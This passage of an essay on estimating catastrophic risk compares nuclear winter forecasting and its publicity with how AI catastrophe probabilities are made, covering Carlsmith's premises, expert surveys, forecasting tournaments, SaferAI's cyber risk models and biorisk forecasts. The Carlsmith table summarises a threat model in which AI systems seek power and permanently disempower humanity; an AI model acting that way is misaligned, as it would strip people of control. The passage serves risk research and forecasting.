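A footnote in the essay puts the smoke threshold at about 100 Tg. The 100-megaton war exceeded it only because the special inputs had raised its smoke nearly tenfold. If each warhead produced a tenth as much smoke, Sagan's threshold would rise to between 5,000 and 20,000 warheads, and the two countries' strategic arsenals might not have exceeded it. Sagan called the threshold crude, but he treated the uncertainty as a reason to aim for fewer than 500 warheads.

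He also argued that extinction would be far worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions, because it would prevent every later generation. Suppose the population stayed at about 5 billion, people lived for 100 years, and the species lasted another 10 million years. The number of people who would never be born is then

5 billion × (10,000,000 / 100) = 500 trillion,

a million times the toll of a war that killed 500 million. By this reckoning, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would matter as much as the certain deaths of 500 million people. Sagan gave no estimate of the chance.

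The sentence about extinction comes from *Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War* (1983), a companion to the TTAPS paper published in *Science* by the biologist Paul Ehrlich and 19 others, including Sagan. Smithsonian magazine credits the sentence to the TTAPS paper itself, but Turco, Toon and colleagues warned in that paper's abstract only of a serious threat to human survivors. The table compares the popular article and the essay with the two papers.

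| Subject | *Parade* | *Foreign Affairs* | The papers in *Science* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold after the baseline war | Inland temperatures of −25 °C, with no correction for the warmth of the oceans | Mentions a correction of about 30%, then leaves it out as "a small margin of safety" | Oceans reduce the cooling by about 30% inland and 70% on the coast |
| War of 100 megatons | Almost as severe as the baseline | The same, with a note that three times as much of the burned fuel becomes smoke | The same, from inputs that raised the smoke nearly tenfold |
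| Extinction | "A real possibility" | "Now seems possible" | "Cannot be excluded" (biology paper) |
| Confidence | Arguments remain "on points of detail" | "General agreement on the overall conclusions" | Results "necessarily imprecise" |

Sagan did warn *Parade* readers that his group might have left out something important and that the effects might be milder than it had calculated. His *Foreign Affairs* essay has several pages on uncertainties. It omits both the ocean correction, which would have reduced the cold, and some effects that would have prolonged it.

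Sagan's claim that only details were in dispute is much harder to defend, because about a year later the National Research Council's range of smoke estimates still allowed for anything from little cooling to catastrophe. Ehrlich went further than Sagan. Maccabee quotes him telling the Washington conference that after a full-scale war "odds are you can kiss the Northern Hemisphere good-bye", and that there was no need to wait for more research.

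### The critics and their case

The best-known scientific attack came from Kerry Emanuel, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Towards a scientific exercise*, a short article in *Nature*, Emanuel (1986) wrote that nuclear winter research had become notorious for its "lack of scientific integrity". He complained that researchers had not quantified the large uncertainties about fires and smoke, that their global models were highly approximate, and that results had appeared in popular publications before peer review.

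His first complaint was a fair criticism of the campaign but a less fair one of the field, which had by then published wide ranges for its smoke estimates. Later that year *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (1986), by the Livermore physicist Joyce Penner, found that the published values allowed either minor or massive effects on climate.

The complaint about peer review is partly right. Scientists had examined the results in April 1983 and *Science* had accepted the paper, but anyone who heard the claims in October had to wait until late December to check the calculations. In a letter in The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists on nuclear winter*, a reader answered the complaint by citing the 1985 SCOPE review. That review is a good defence of the theory, but it does not justify publicising the claims before the calculations in 1983.

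George Rathjens of MIT called nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public" he could remember. The physicist Russell Seitz, the most persistent critic, quotes the remark in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016). Rathjens was part of the debate, since Sagan, in his essay, thanked him and Edward Teller for discussing or reviewing an earlier version.

Seitz wrote in *The National Interest* in autumn 1986 that the theory was dead, and gave Emanuel's phrase about scientific integrity as the cause. According to bleu255's *1986 The National Interest fall issue with Russell Seitz*, the George C. Marshall Institute paid for part of this work. The institute supported the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against missiles. Sagan had argued that even a good shield would let through enough warheads to cause a nuclear winter, so the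 institute had a reason to want the theory discredited. This motive is a reason to check Seitz's claims carefully, but it isn't evidence about how much smoke a burning city would produce.

Fred Singer, another opponent, was right that smoke traps heat, although he greatly overrated the effect, and he made the better forecast about Kuwait.

When Sagan presented the National Research Council panel's study as an endorsement of TTAPS, Jonathan Katz, a physicist who had served on the panel, replied in the *New York Times* that the study had stressed very large uncertainties and that the problem "does not need partisans claiming that it is settled". His criticism was narrower than Rathjens's and more damaging, because he knew what the panel had concluded.

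Sagan's defenders make three main arguments. The possible harm was enormous, so waiting for certainty was itself risky. He stated the uncertainties, at least in the longer essay. The leaders of both superpowers took notice.

### Did the campaign change policy?

The campaign brought attention. Sagan and other scientists testified to Congress several times in 1984 and 1985, and Congress twice ordered the Defense Department to review the science and its implications for policy. Scouras and colleagues count eleven comprehensive studies in the eight years after TTAPS, by more than 25 researchers in four countries. But some of this interest predated the campaign. The House had held a hearing in September 1982 in response to Crutzen and Birks, and the government was already paying for research.

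In a February 1985 newspaper interview, Reagan compared nuclear winter with the volcanic "year without a summer" of 1816. According to Smithsonian magazine, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence. In a 2000 interview, Gorbachev called the scientists' models "a great stimulus to us" to act.

These remarks show that both men had heard the warning, but they are weaker evidence that it changed what they did. NTI's *When the People's Astronomer Risked his Reputation* credits the *Parade* article with changing the debate about whether a nuclear war was winnable. Reagan had already said in a radio address in April 1982, 18 months before the article appeared, that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Gorbachev had other reasons to want fewer weapons, including their cost, and politicians' later accounts of their motives are not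 very reliable.

People used nuclear winter to support policies they already favoured. The Defense Department concluded in 1985 that it only strengthened the case for deterrence. Reagan used it to justify the missile shield, and Soviet officials used it against the American idea of a limited nuclear war. Maccabee, a physician and former president of a civil-defence group, thought it was a reason to build more accurate weapons and better shelters. Ossoff (2016) describes the same split between advocates of disarmament and advocates of smaller warheads.

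By March 1985, John Ahearne of the research institute Resources for the Future had said, in a talk published in Resources, that the implications of nuclear winter depended on what a person already thought about nuclear war. He expected nuclear winter to matter most to countries such as India and Brazil, which might have thought they were a safe distance from a war.

Scouras and colleagues found "no definitive evidence" that nuclear winter significantly influenced the arms reductions of the late 1980s. They concluded, more strongly, that the debate had essentially no effect on policy.

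### Did it cost the field its credibility?

Scouras and colleagues consider four reasons why government interest faded, and they put the end of the Cold War first. The others are that the proposed remedies were impractical, that scientists could not resolve the uncertainties, and that the subject was political from the start. They think the politics gave some officials "a ready excuse" to ignore the science.

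Their publication counts don't fit this ranking very well. The number of papers peaked soon after 1983 and was down to one or two a year by 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. The Scientist's *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold* described the theory in May 1989 as having faded from public view, six months before the Berlin Wall fell. The end of the Cold War explains why research had almost stopped by 1994 much better than it explains the earlier decline. That decline might reflect improving relations between the superpowers, damage from the controversy, or the usual drop after a burst of work on a new idea. The counts are too small to separate these explanations. They do rule out the popular explanation that Sagan's failed forecast about Kuwait caused the decline, because the forecast came in 1991, when little research was left.

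More careful publicity might not have kept officials interested. Scouras and colleagues found that scientists' and policy analysts' views on nuclear winter were highly correlated with their views on nuclear weapons. If people judged the theory by their views on weapons, better wording would probably have changed few minds. The theory also threatened the missile shield, and the shield's supporters would have attacked the theory however modestly Sagan had written.

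The overstatement probably did harm by setting the standard against which people judged later estimates. When Thompson and Schneider lowered the estimate in 1986, they wrote that the global apocalypse of the first studies had a "vanishingly low level of probability". They still thought mass starvation was possible, which would be among the worst disasters in history. But compared with a warning of human extinction, their estimate looked like a retreat, and Seitz could present it as the theory's collapse. Some of the theory's supporters also kept overstating their case. In a 1989 letter to *The Scientist*, Malone wrote that the SCOPE study had resolved the scientific issue in 1985, although the study had described the removal of smoke by rain as a major uncertainty.

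### Erring on the side of least drama

Sagan thought scientists were more likely to understate the danger than to overstate it. He wrote in *Parade* that a tradition of conservatism, which generally works well in science, had repeatedly led them to underestimate the effects of nuclear weapons. Fallout, damage to satellites and the threat to the ozone layer had all surprised them. He asked whether, with billions of lives at stake, it was more conservative to assume that the results would be better or worse than calculated.

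Thirty years later, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) made a general argument of this kind in *Climate change prediction*. They proposed that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", meaning that their predictions are more often too mild than too alarming. They attributed this to professional norms of restraint, scepticism and lack of emotion, which make a dramatic result seem to need more evidence than a dull one.

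One of their examples is sea level, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had projected would rise by less than 2 mm a year from 1993 to 2006. Satellites measured a rise of about 3.3 mm a year. In another example, NASA scientists warned in February 1992 that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The polar air warmed early, no hole appeared, and critics accused the scientists of crying wolf. An incident like that gives scientists a strong reason to be more cautious next time.

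A few examples cannot establish a general tendency, and Brysse and her co-authors acknowledged some overestimates. Global temperature is a good test because there are many old forecasts to check. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) examined 17 forecasts published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did after the researchers allowed for errors in the assumed emissions and other influences on climate. The IPCC reported that 111 of 114 model runs warmed faster than the real world over the short period from 1998 to 2012. These results don't suggest that scientists underestimate everything.

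The bias seems more likely where researchers leave out a process because they do not understand it well. The ozone panel of 1985 omitted the surface reactions that turned out to cause the Antarctic hole, and the IPCC's 2007 range for sea level excluded faster changes in ice-sheet flow. Leaving a process out amounts to assuming that its effect is zero, even though it can look cautious. An omission can also make an estimate too high, as when the early nuclear winter models overestimated the cooling because they left out the oceans.

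Criticism of overstatement can also push scientists to understate risks. According to Smithsonian magazine, the climate scientist Michael Mann has written that political attacks have led colleagues to emphasize best-case scenarios.

Stephen Schneider, who had helped to lower the nuclear winter estimates, said in *Discover* magazine in 1989 that scientists owe the public the whole truth, with all the doubts and qualifications. But to win support for action, he said, they also need media coverage, which rewards frightening scenarios and simple statements. He called this a "double ethical bind" and said that each scientist had to find a balance between being effective and being honest. Critics often quoted this as an admission that climate scientists exaggerate, and left out his next sentence, "I hope that means being both." He later recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty,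 with longer articles and books for readers who want the details.

### Does admitting uncertainty lower trust?

Schneider's dilemma rests on the assumption that honesty about doubt makes a warning less effective. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes five experiments that tested part of this assumption with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure about a subject such as unemployment, migration or global warming, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal warning that the true value might be higher or lower. People who read about the uncertainty noticed it, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the warning was verbal.

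Most of those figures described the present or the past, and few readers would have found them frightening. In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019) tested a forecast of harm by showing a representative sample of Americans a prediction of sea-level rise. Adding both a best and a worst case to the single figure increased trust in the scientists, but adding only a worst case did not. The benefit also disappeared when the text added that nobody could quantify the full effects because storm surges are unpredictable. So readers seem to accept a range more readily than an admission that the range is incomplete. This makes nuclear winter estimates harder to communicate, because a missing process may matter more than any of the listed uncertainties.

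Readers can trust a balanced message more and still be less persuaded by it. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) gave British participants either a persuasive text or a balanced one that disclosed risks and uncertainties. For nuclear power, readers rated the balanced text as more trustworthy, but those who read the persuasive text supported nuclear power more strongly. For COVID-19 vaccines, readers trusted the two texts equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated. Stephen Schneider's conflict between being honest and being effective therefore appeared for nuclear power but not for vaccines.

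All three studies measured reactions to a single message, whereas the nuclear winter estimates changed after the public had heard them. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) ran the closest experiment to that situation, reported in *The negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. They gave 328 British adults a government announcement about how well a vaccine worked, worded either as certain or as uncertain, and then showed everyone conflicting information. Trust in the government fell further among those who had read the certain version. The difference was 0.34 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect, and the difference in intentions to be vaccinated was the same size. The experiment took one sitting, while the revisions to nuclear winter took years, but it supports ESA's decision to tell the public in advance that the estimate for 2024 YR4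 would probably change.

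## How are AI catastrophe figures made, and how have they changed?

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated about a 5 percent chance that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Reviewers then put their own numbers into the same argument and got answers ranging from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent, a factor of almost four million. Published estimates of soot or ozone loss have never varied nearly that much, although estimates of the chance of nuclear war have.

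An AI catastrophe estimate gives the probability or expected size of mass harm that AI causes or enables over a stated period. A timeline forecast gives the date when AI will reach some level of ability. People often confuse the two, but a timeline forecast alone doesn't give the probability or size of any harm.

### Surveys of researchers

In October 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In one question, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5 percent. A minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to about 16 percent.

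Other respondents estimated how likely the same outcome was to result specifically from humans' inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10 percent. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. The added detail probably made the outcome easier to imagine, as it does in other long chains of events.

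Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116.

The date for tasks had been 2060 in the group's 2022 survey, so it moved 13 years earlier in one year. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 percent in both surveys. Either the respondents thought the date hardly affected the danger, or many of them gave 5 percent as a conventional way of saying "unlikely, but possible".

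In a newer project, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit, is running a three-year panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests). FRI questions the same people repeatedly, so a change in the results is less likely to come from a change in who answers.

The wording of one question also led to a misinterpretation. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what share of the panel would later choose each description as the best match for actual progress. FRI's report at first treated the answers as probabilities of the three scenarios. FRI revised the report after critics pointed out the difference.

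### Tournaments

FRI had earlier tested whether debate and incentives would bring forecasters' estimates closer together. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting catastrophes. Hadshar explains that FRI rewarded participants across the tournament's four stages for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

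| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap between superforecasters and experts. But the two groups nearly agreed on catastrophes from natural diseases. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives median estimates of 1 percent for superforecasters and 0.85 percent for biological risk experts. They probably agreed because both groups could start from the long historical record of natural pandemics.

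For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), FRI brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find the source of their disagreement. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. Both groups looked for events in the next few years that might change their minds, but they expected one of the best they found to narrow the gap by only about 1 percentage point.

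By 2025 some of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by that year, and experts had given 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. On four questions about AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts had given them 24.6 percent.

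FRI found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects, and that accuracy on the short-term questions was not related to how much long-term risk a person expected. The results are evidence that both groups underestimated the speed of AI progress, but they don't show whether the experts' higher figures for extinction risk are more accurate.

### Multiplying premises

Carlsmith's report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), divides the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. It gives each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

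| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, highly capable AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
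| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1 percent.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent. He did not publish six new numbers, so readers could not tell which premises had changed. Modest changes would be enough to produce the increase. For example, raising the first premise to 90 percent and the third to 60 percent gives 10.7 percent.

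Nate Soares, the reviewer whose figure was above 77 percent, objected that this method tends to produce estimates that are too low. People hesitate to give any premise a probability close to 1, but even six premises at 90 percent each multiply to only 53 percent. People may also fail to imagine how different the world would be if all the earlier premises had come true. A chain of premises also covers only one route to disaster, so other routes would add to the total.

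The method's main benefit is that it shows where people disagree. Someone who thinks 5 percent is absurdly high has to say which premise's probability is too high. But anyone can get almost any answer by adjusting six judgements a little in the same direction, and there are no data to constrain most of them.

### From test scores to damage

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, tries to base more of the chain on measurements. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, first estimate the harm from some activity without AI, and then ask specialists how AI with a given level of ability would change each number. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They calculate risk as

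number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

One of the nine models concerns criminal groups of about ten people who encrypt the files of small and medium-sized companies and demand a ransom. The team started with about 700 groups and individuals that carry out ransomware attacks. It assumed that a third were of the right type and that 40 percent of that third attacked companies of this size. It also assumed that 40 percent of those that remained stole data as well, and that 29 percent of the data thieves got in through software flaws. After rounding, this left 10 groups.

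The number of attempts was harder to estimate because criminals rarely report their failures. The team calculated 150 a year from the working time available, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the income a group would need to stay motivated. It chose 200. The two higher figures assume that about 10 percent of attempts succeed, so they depend on the next factor in the formula. If the true success rate were 5 percent, both figures would double, but the estimated number of successful attacks would stay the same.

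With the most likely values, 10 groups each making 200 attempts a year would succeed about 200 times in total. If 30 percent of victims paid a ransom of $100,000, the groups would collect about $6 million. The model itself uses wide ranges instead of single values, such as 1 to 40 groups, and estimates economic damage rather than only ransoms.

To estimate the effect of AI, the team asked nine cybersecurity experts how each number in the model would change if an AI system could solve a certain task from a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) but nothing harder. Each expert gave 50 estimates with ranges, discussed them with the others, and revised them. A computer then drew values at random from the ranges many times to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

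Asking experts for thousands of such estimates would have been expensive, so for the other eight models the team had an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five kinds of specialist. On the ransomware model, Claude's probabilities were on average within 6 percent of the human experts', but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts sometimes expected an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as Claude did.

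Seven of the nine models showed higher risk with the best AI of October 2025 than with no AI, and the estimates rose further for an AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks. In the other two, AI seemed to reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to an artefact, because the simulated specialists gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the averages. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published them so that other experts could identify the inputs they dispute.

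The team also tested its review process by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This shows that an expert can catch some bad inputs, but the test was very small, with only one reviewer, and it could not reveal a process missing from the model.

### Bayesian networks

Each SaferAI model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects and each item's probability depends on the items pointing to it. These networks can represent correlations that simpler models leave out.

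Suppose an attack has four steps, and there is an even chance that the attacker's AI system is good at this kind of work. If it is, each step succeeds 80 percent of the time, and if it isn't, 20 percent. The average success rate for each step is 50 percent. An analyst who treated the steps as independent would calculate

0.5⁴ ≈ 6 percent.

But the same AI system helps with all four steps, so the right calculation is

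0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.2⁴ ≈ 21 percent,

more than three times as high.

Analysts can also update a network with new evidence. Suppose good systems pass a test 90 percent of the time and poor ones 10 percent. If the attacker's system passes, the probability that it is good rises from 50 to 90 percent, and the attack's chance of success rises to about 37 percent. The numbers in this example are invented, and in real cases analysts have to get most of the numbers from experts.

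*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using larger networks to decide when a risk has become intolerable. Companies now mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. A network could instead estimate the probability of an outcome, such as the more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage that a California law uses as part of its definition of catastrophic risk. The proposal is still a research plan, and it leaves open whether one big network or several small ones would work better.

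Jackson and colleagues describe two practical limits. The number of probabilities can grow exponentially with the number of causes, so an item with ten yes-or-no causes needs up to 1,024. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they can't represent feedback, such as profitable attacks attracting more attackers or heavy losses leading companies to improve their defences.

### An estimate of one harm

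The most informative estimate of AI catastrophe so far is one of epidemic risk that researchers have been able to compare with later results. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed more than 100,000 people. They also estimated how that risk would change if large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, acquired certain abilities. The table gives the experts' medians.

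| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of fixing failed experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

An increase from 0.3 to 1.5 percent would raise the expected toll from at least 300 deaths a year to at least 1,500. The order of the second and third rows is surprising, since making a live virus seems much more dangerous than passing a test. The difference may only be noise in the medians, but it suggests that the experts did not know precisely what the test result would mean.

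Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, FRI and the nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already had. The experts had given their 1.5 percent estimate for a hypothetical future, and they might have imagined AI that was also better at many other things, so 1.5 percent may not be what they would estimate after o3.

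A later survey supports this doubt. After August 2025, FRI questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a median probability of 0.3 percent for a human-caused outbreak in 2028. This matches the original baseline, even though o3 had passed the test and the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys did not have the same participants, so the comparison is rough. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a factor of 200.

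The same people also predicted the result of an experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out three laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Half of them could use the internet, and the other half could also use mid-2025 LLMs. The median forecaster expected 12 percent of the internet-only group and 27 percent of the LLM group to complete all three tasks. In fact, 6.6 percent of the internet-only group (about five people) and 5.2 percent of the LLM group (about four) did so.

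The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from LLMs, but it found nothing close to the benefit forecasters had expected. It also suggests that a written test might overstate the danger, because someone can know how to fix an experiment without being able to carry one out.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the result and answered again. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The estimates also moved closer together. The median would rise to 0.7 percent if a future trial found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with LLMs and only 5 percent without them.

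Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence about current ones. But the estimate is now explicitly tied to a repeatable experiment, unlike any general estimate of extinction risk.

### Timelines that moved both ways

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote an earlier scenario in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls that scenario a "basically reasonable history" of the next four years. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI until 2024, then founded the AI Futures Project.

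The scenario's supporting model used measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long skilled people take over them. It had been doubling every several months. In one version of the *AI 2027* model, which its authors gave a lot of weight, each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, the total time for all later doublings, however many there are, is

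4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 × 10 = 45 months.

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting length. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal objected that this result came from the chosen curve rather than the data, and that the authors had given little justification for the curve. Because the problem was structural, better measurements of the starting point would not have solved it. The authors accepted some of the criticisms, changed the model, and replaced it with a new one at the end of the year.

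The forecasts first moved later and then earlier.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | 2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| November 2025 | The same | About 2030 |
| Around the end of 2025 | AI so good at programming that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than give it up | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
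| Early 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | The same | Slightly earlier |

The third and fourth rows come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which reports that Eli Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount to that of his colleague Kokotajlo. For the August update, the AI Futures Project added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up its users' work, and became more confident though the dates hardly changed.

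The project's dates have moved both earlier and later, which is a mildly good sign for the same reason as with asteroid odds. But its milestones changed too, so its track record is hard to score.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, panelists forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

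Part of the gap comes from the forecasts' different milestones. AI could replace a company's programmers well before it outperformed nearly every lawyer, teacher and manager. But Kokotajlo's mid-2028 is almost twenty years before the superforecasters' date, so they probably also disagree about how fast AI will progress.

The panel's short-term answers fit poorly together. The experts expected METR's time horizon, at 80 percent reliability, to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. At that pace it would reach eight hours in the second half of 2027, but the experts' median date for eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. The experts may have expected progress to slow, or they may not have compared their answers to the two questions.

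In Carlsmith's argument, an earlier date for the necessary AI directly raises the probability of the first premise. If that AI were certain to arrive before 2070, the premise's probability would rise from 65 to 100 percent, and the total probability of catastrophe from 5.1 to 7.9 percent. Any larger increase would have to come from the later premises, for example because people had less time to make the systems safe. METR (2025) and FRI tried to study the link between faster AI progress and harm by asking eight experts and ten superforecasters what would happen to society if AI research sped up sharply. A group that small can show which questions people disagree about, but its medians are not very reliable.

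### Can governments use these figures?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a probability deserves weight if it comes from a record of similar events or from a well-tested theory. Asteroid counts are such a record, and chlorine chemistry is such a theory. Estimates of extinction from AI have neither, so they rest on personal judgement.

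Some forecasters are demonstrably better than others on ordinary questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this skill may not carry over to very rare events, where nobody can check it. A forecaster who says 1 percent when the true probability is 0.01 percent would almost never lose points for the mistake. FRI's results support their argument. Accuracy on short-term questions did not predict people's views on long-term risk, and the forecasters who did best on the laboratory trial gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18 percent, not far from the whole group's 0.3 percent.

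*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts can't even list the AI catastrophes to which they would assign probabilities. It still proposes making estimates, with one team inventing detailed disasters and a separate team of underwriters estimating their likelihood and cost. The US government already requires something similar of insurers, who must estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta. Inventing AI disasters would add to the list of imagined events, but nobody would know how many were still missing.

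One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments can't avoid judging probabilities, because a government that does nothing about a risk has in effect treated it as small. Numbers also make these judgements easier to challenge, since "1 percent" is more specific than "unlikely". Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, made the general case for such numbers in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). This is a good argument for stating a judgement openly, but the judgement can still be inaccurate, and a figure with a decimal point can look as if it was measured.

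SaferAI defends imperfect models by arguing that they can improve. The nuclear industry's early risk estimates were also disputed, and they became more useful as engineers revised them. That comparison works best for cyberattacks, where criminal activity produces new data every day, and less well for rare events. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* lists a July 2026 study of one such event, a catastrophic attack on the US power grid. To count as catastrophic, the attack would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week, some 10,000 times the disruption caused by any cyberattack on a grid so far.

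Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is persuasive against a single probability of extinction this century, because careful groups still disagree by a factor of ten or more after debate and several years of evidence. It is weaker against estimates of narrower harms that depend on stated, testable conditions. Forecasters changed their epidemic estimates when the laboratory trial produced a result, and anyone who disputes the ransomware model can replace one of its inputs.

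Even the epidemic study's comparison of policies rests on judgement. Its experts thought that safeguards would cut the risk from 1.25 to 0.4 percent, and nobody has measured either figure. But a government could choose to screen DNA orders without trusting these figures, because screening is fairly cheap and would also help against attackers who don't use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates. The dispute matters most for costly measures, such as halting the development of advanced AI, which may be justified if the risk of extinction is 10 percent but would be much harder to defend if it is 0.01 percent.

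## Which ways of handling model uncertainty carry over to AI?

The scientists who studied nuclear winter, ozone loss and asteroid impacts could not observe those catastrophes in full, but they found ways to expose mistakes in their estimates. AI researchers could copy six of these practices, and some already have. Jackson and colleagues compare AI risk models with reactor studies and climate models. Comparisons with research on nuclear winter, ozone loss and asteroid impacts are harder to find in the AI literature, so most of the comparisons below are inferences.

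| Practice | Who does it for AI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing every link | Carlsmith, SaferAI, the AI Futures Project | Yes, except for details that would help an attacker |
| Comparing models on shared inputs | Nobody in full; some surveys share definitions | Yes, for finding out why models disagree |
| Counting the hazard | Incident databases, in part | No, for the total risk |
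| Testing parts of the chain | Active Site; SaferAI plans to | Yes, but the results soon go out of date |
| Checking revisions for drift | The AI Futures Project, in part | Yes, for the probability of a fixed event by a fixed date |
| Allowing for error in the model | Some members of the AI Futures Project | Yes, as a check on very low or very high figures |

### What is different about AI

Ord and colleagues distinguish three places where a risk estimate can go wrong: the background theory, the model derived from it, and the calculation. Astronomers start from a theory of gravity that hardly anyone doubts. The Castle Bravo physicists also had a sound theory, but they made a mistake in the model. Lord Kelvin got the theory wrong when he estimated from the Earth's heat loss that it was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces more heat. AI forecasters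 have no equations that connect a system's abilities to deaths or damage. They rely on judgement for most of the steps in between, and an error like Kelvin's would be hard for them to notice.

AI systems and the defences against them change between one estimate and the next, whereas soot absorbs as much light today as it did in 1983. The experts at Jackson's workshop mostly thought modellers should revise a risk model when something important happens, such as the release of a much more capable system or a new kind of attack. A fixed yearly schedule could be far too slow.

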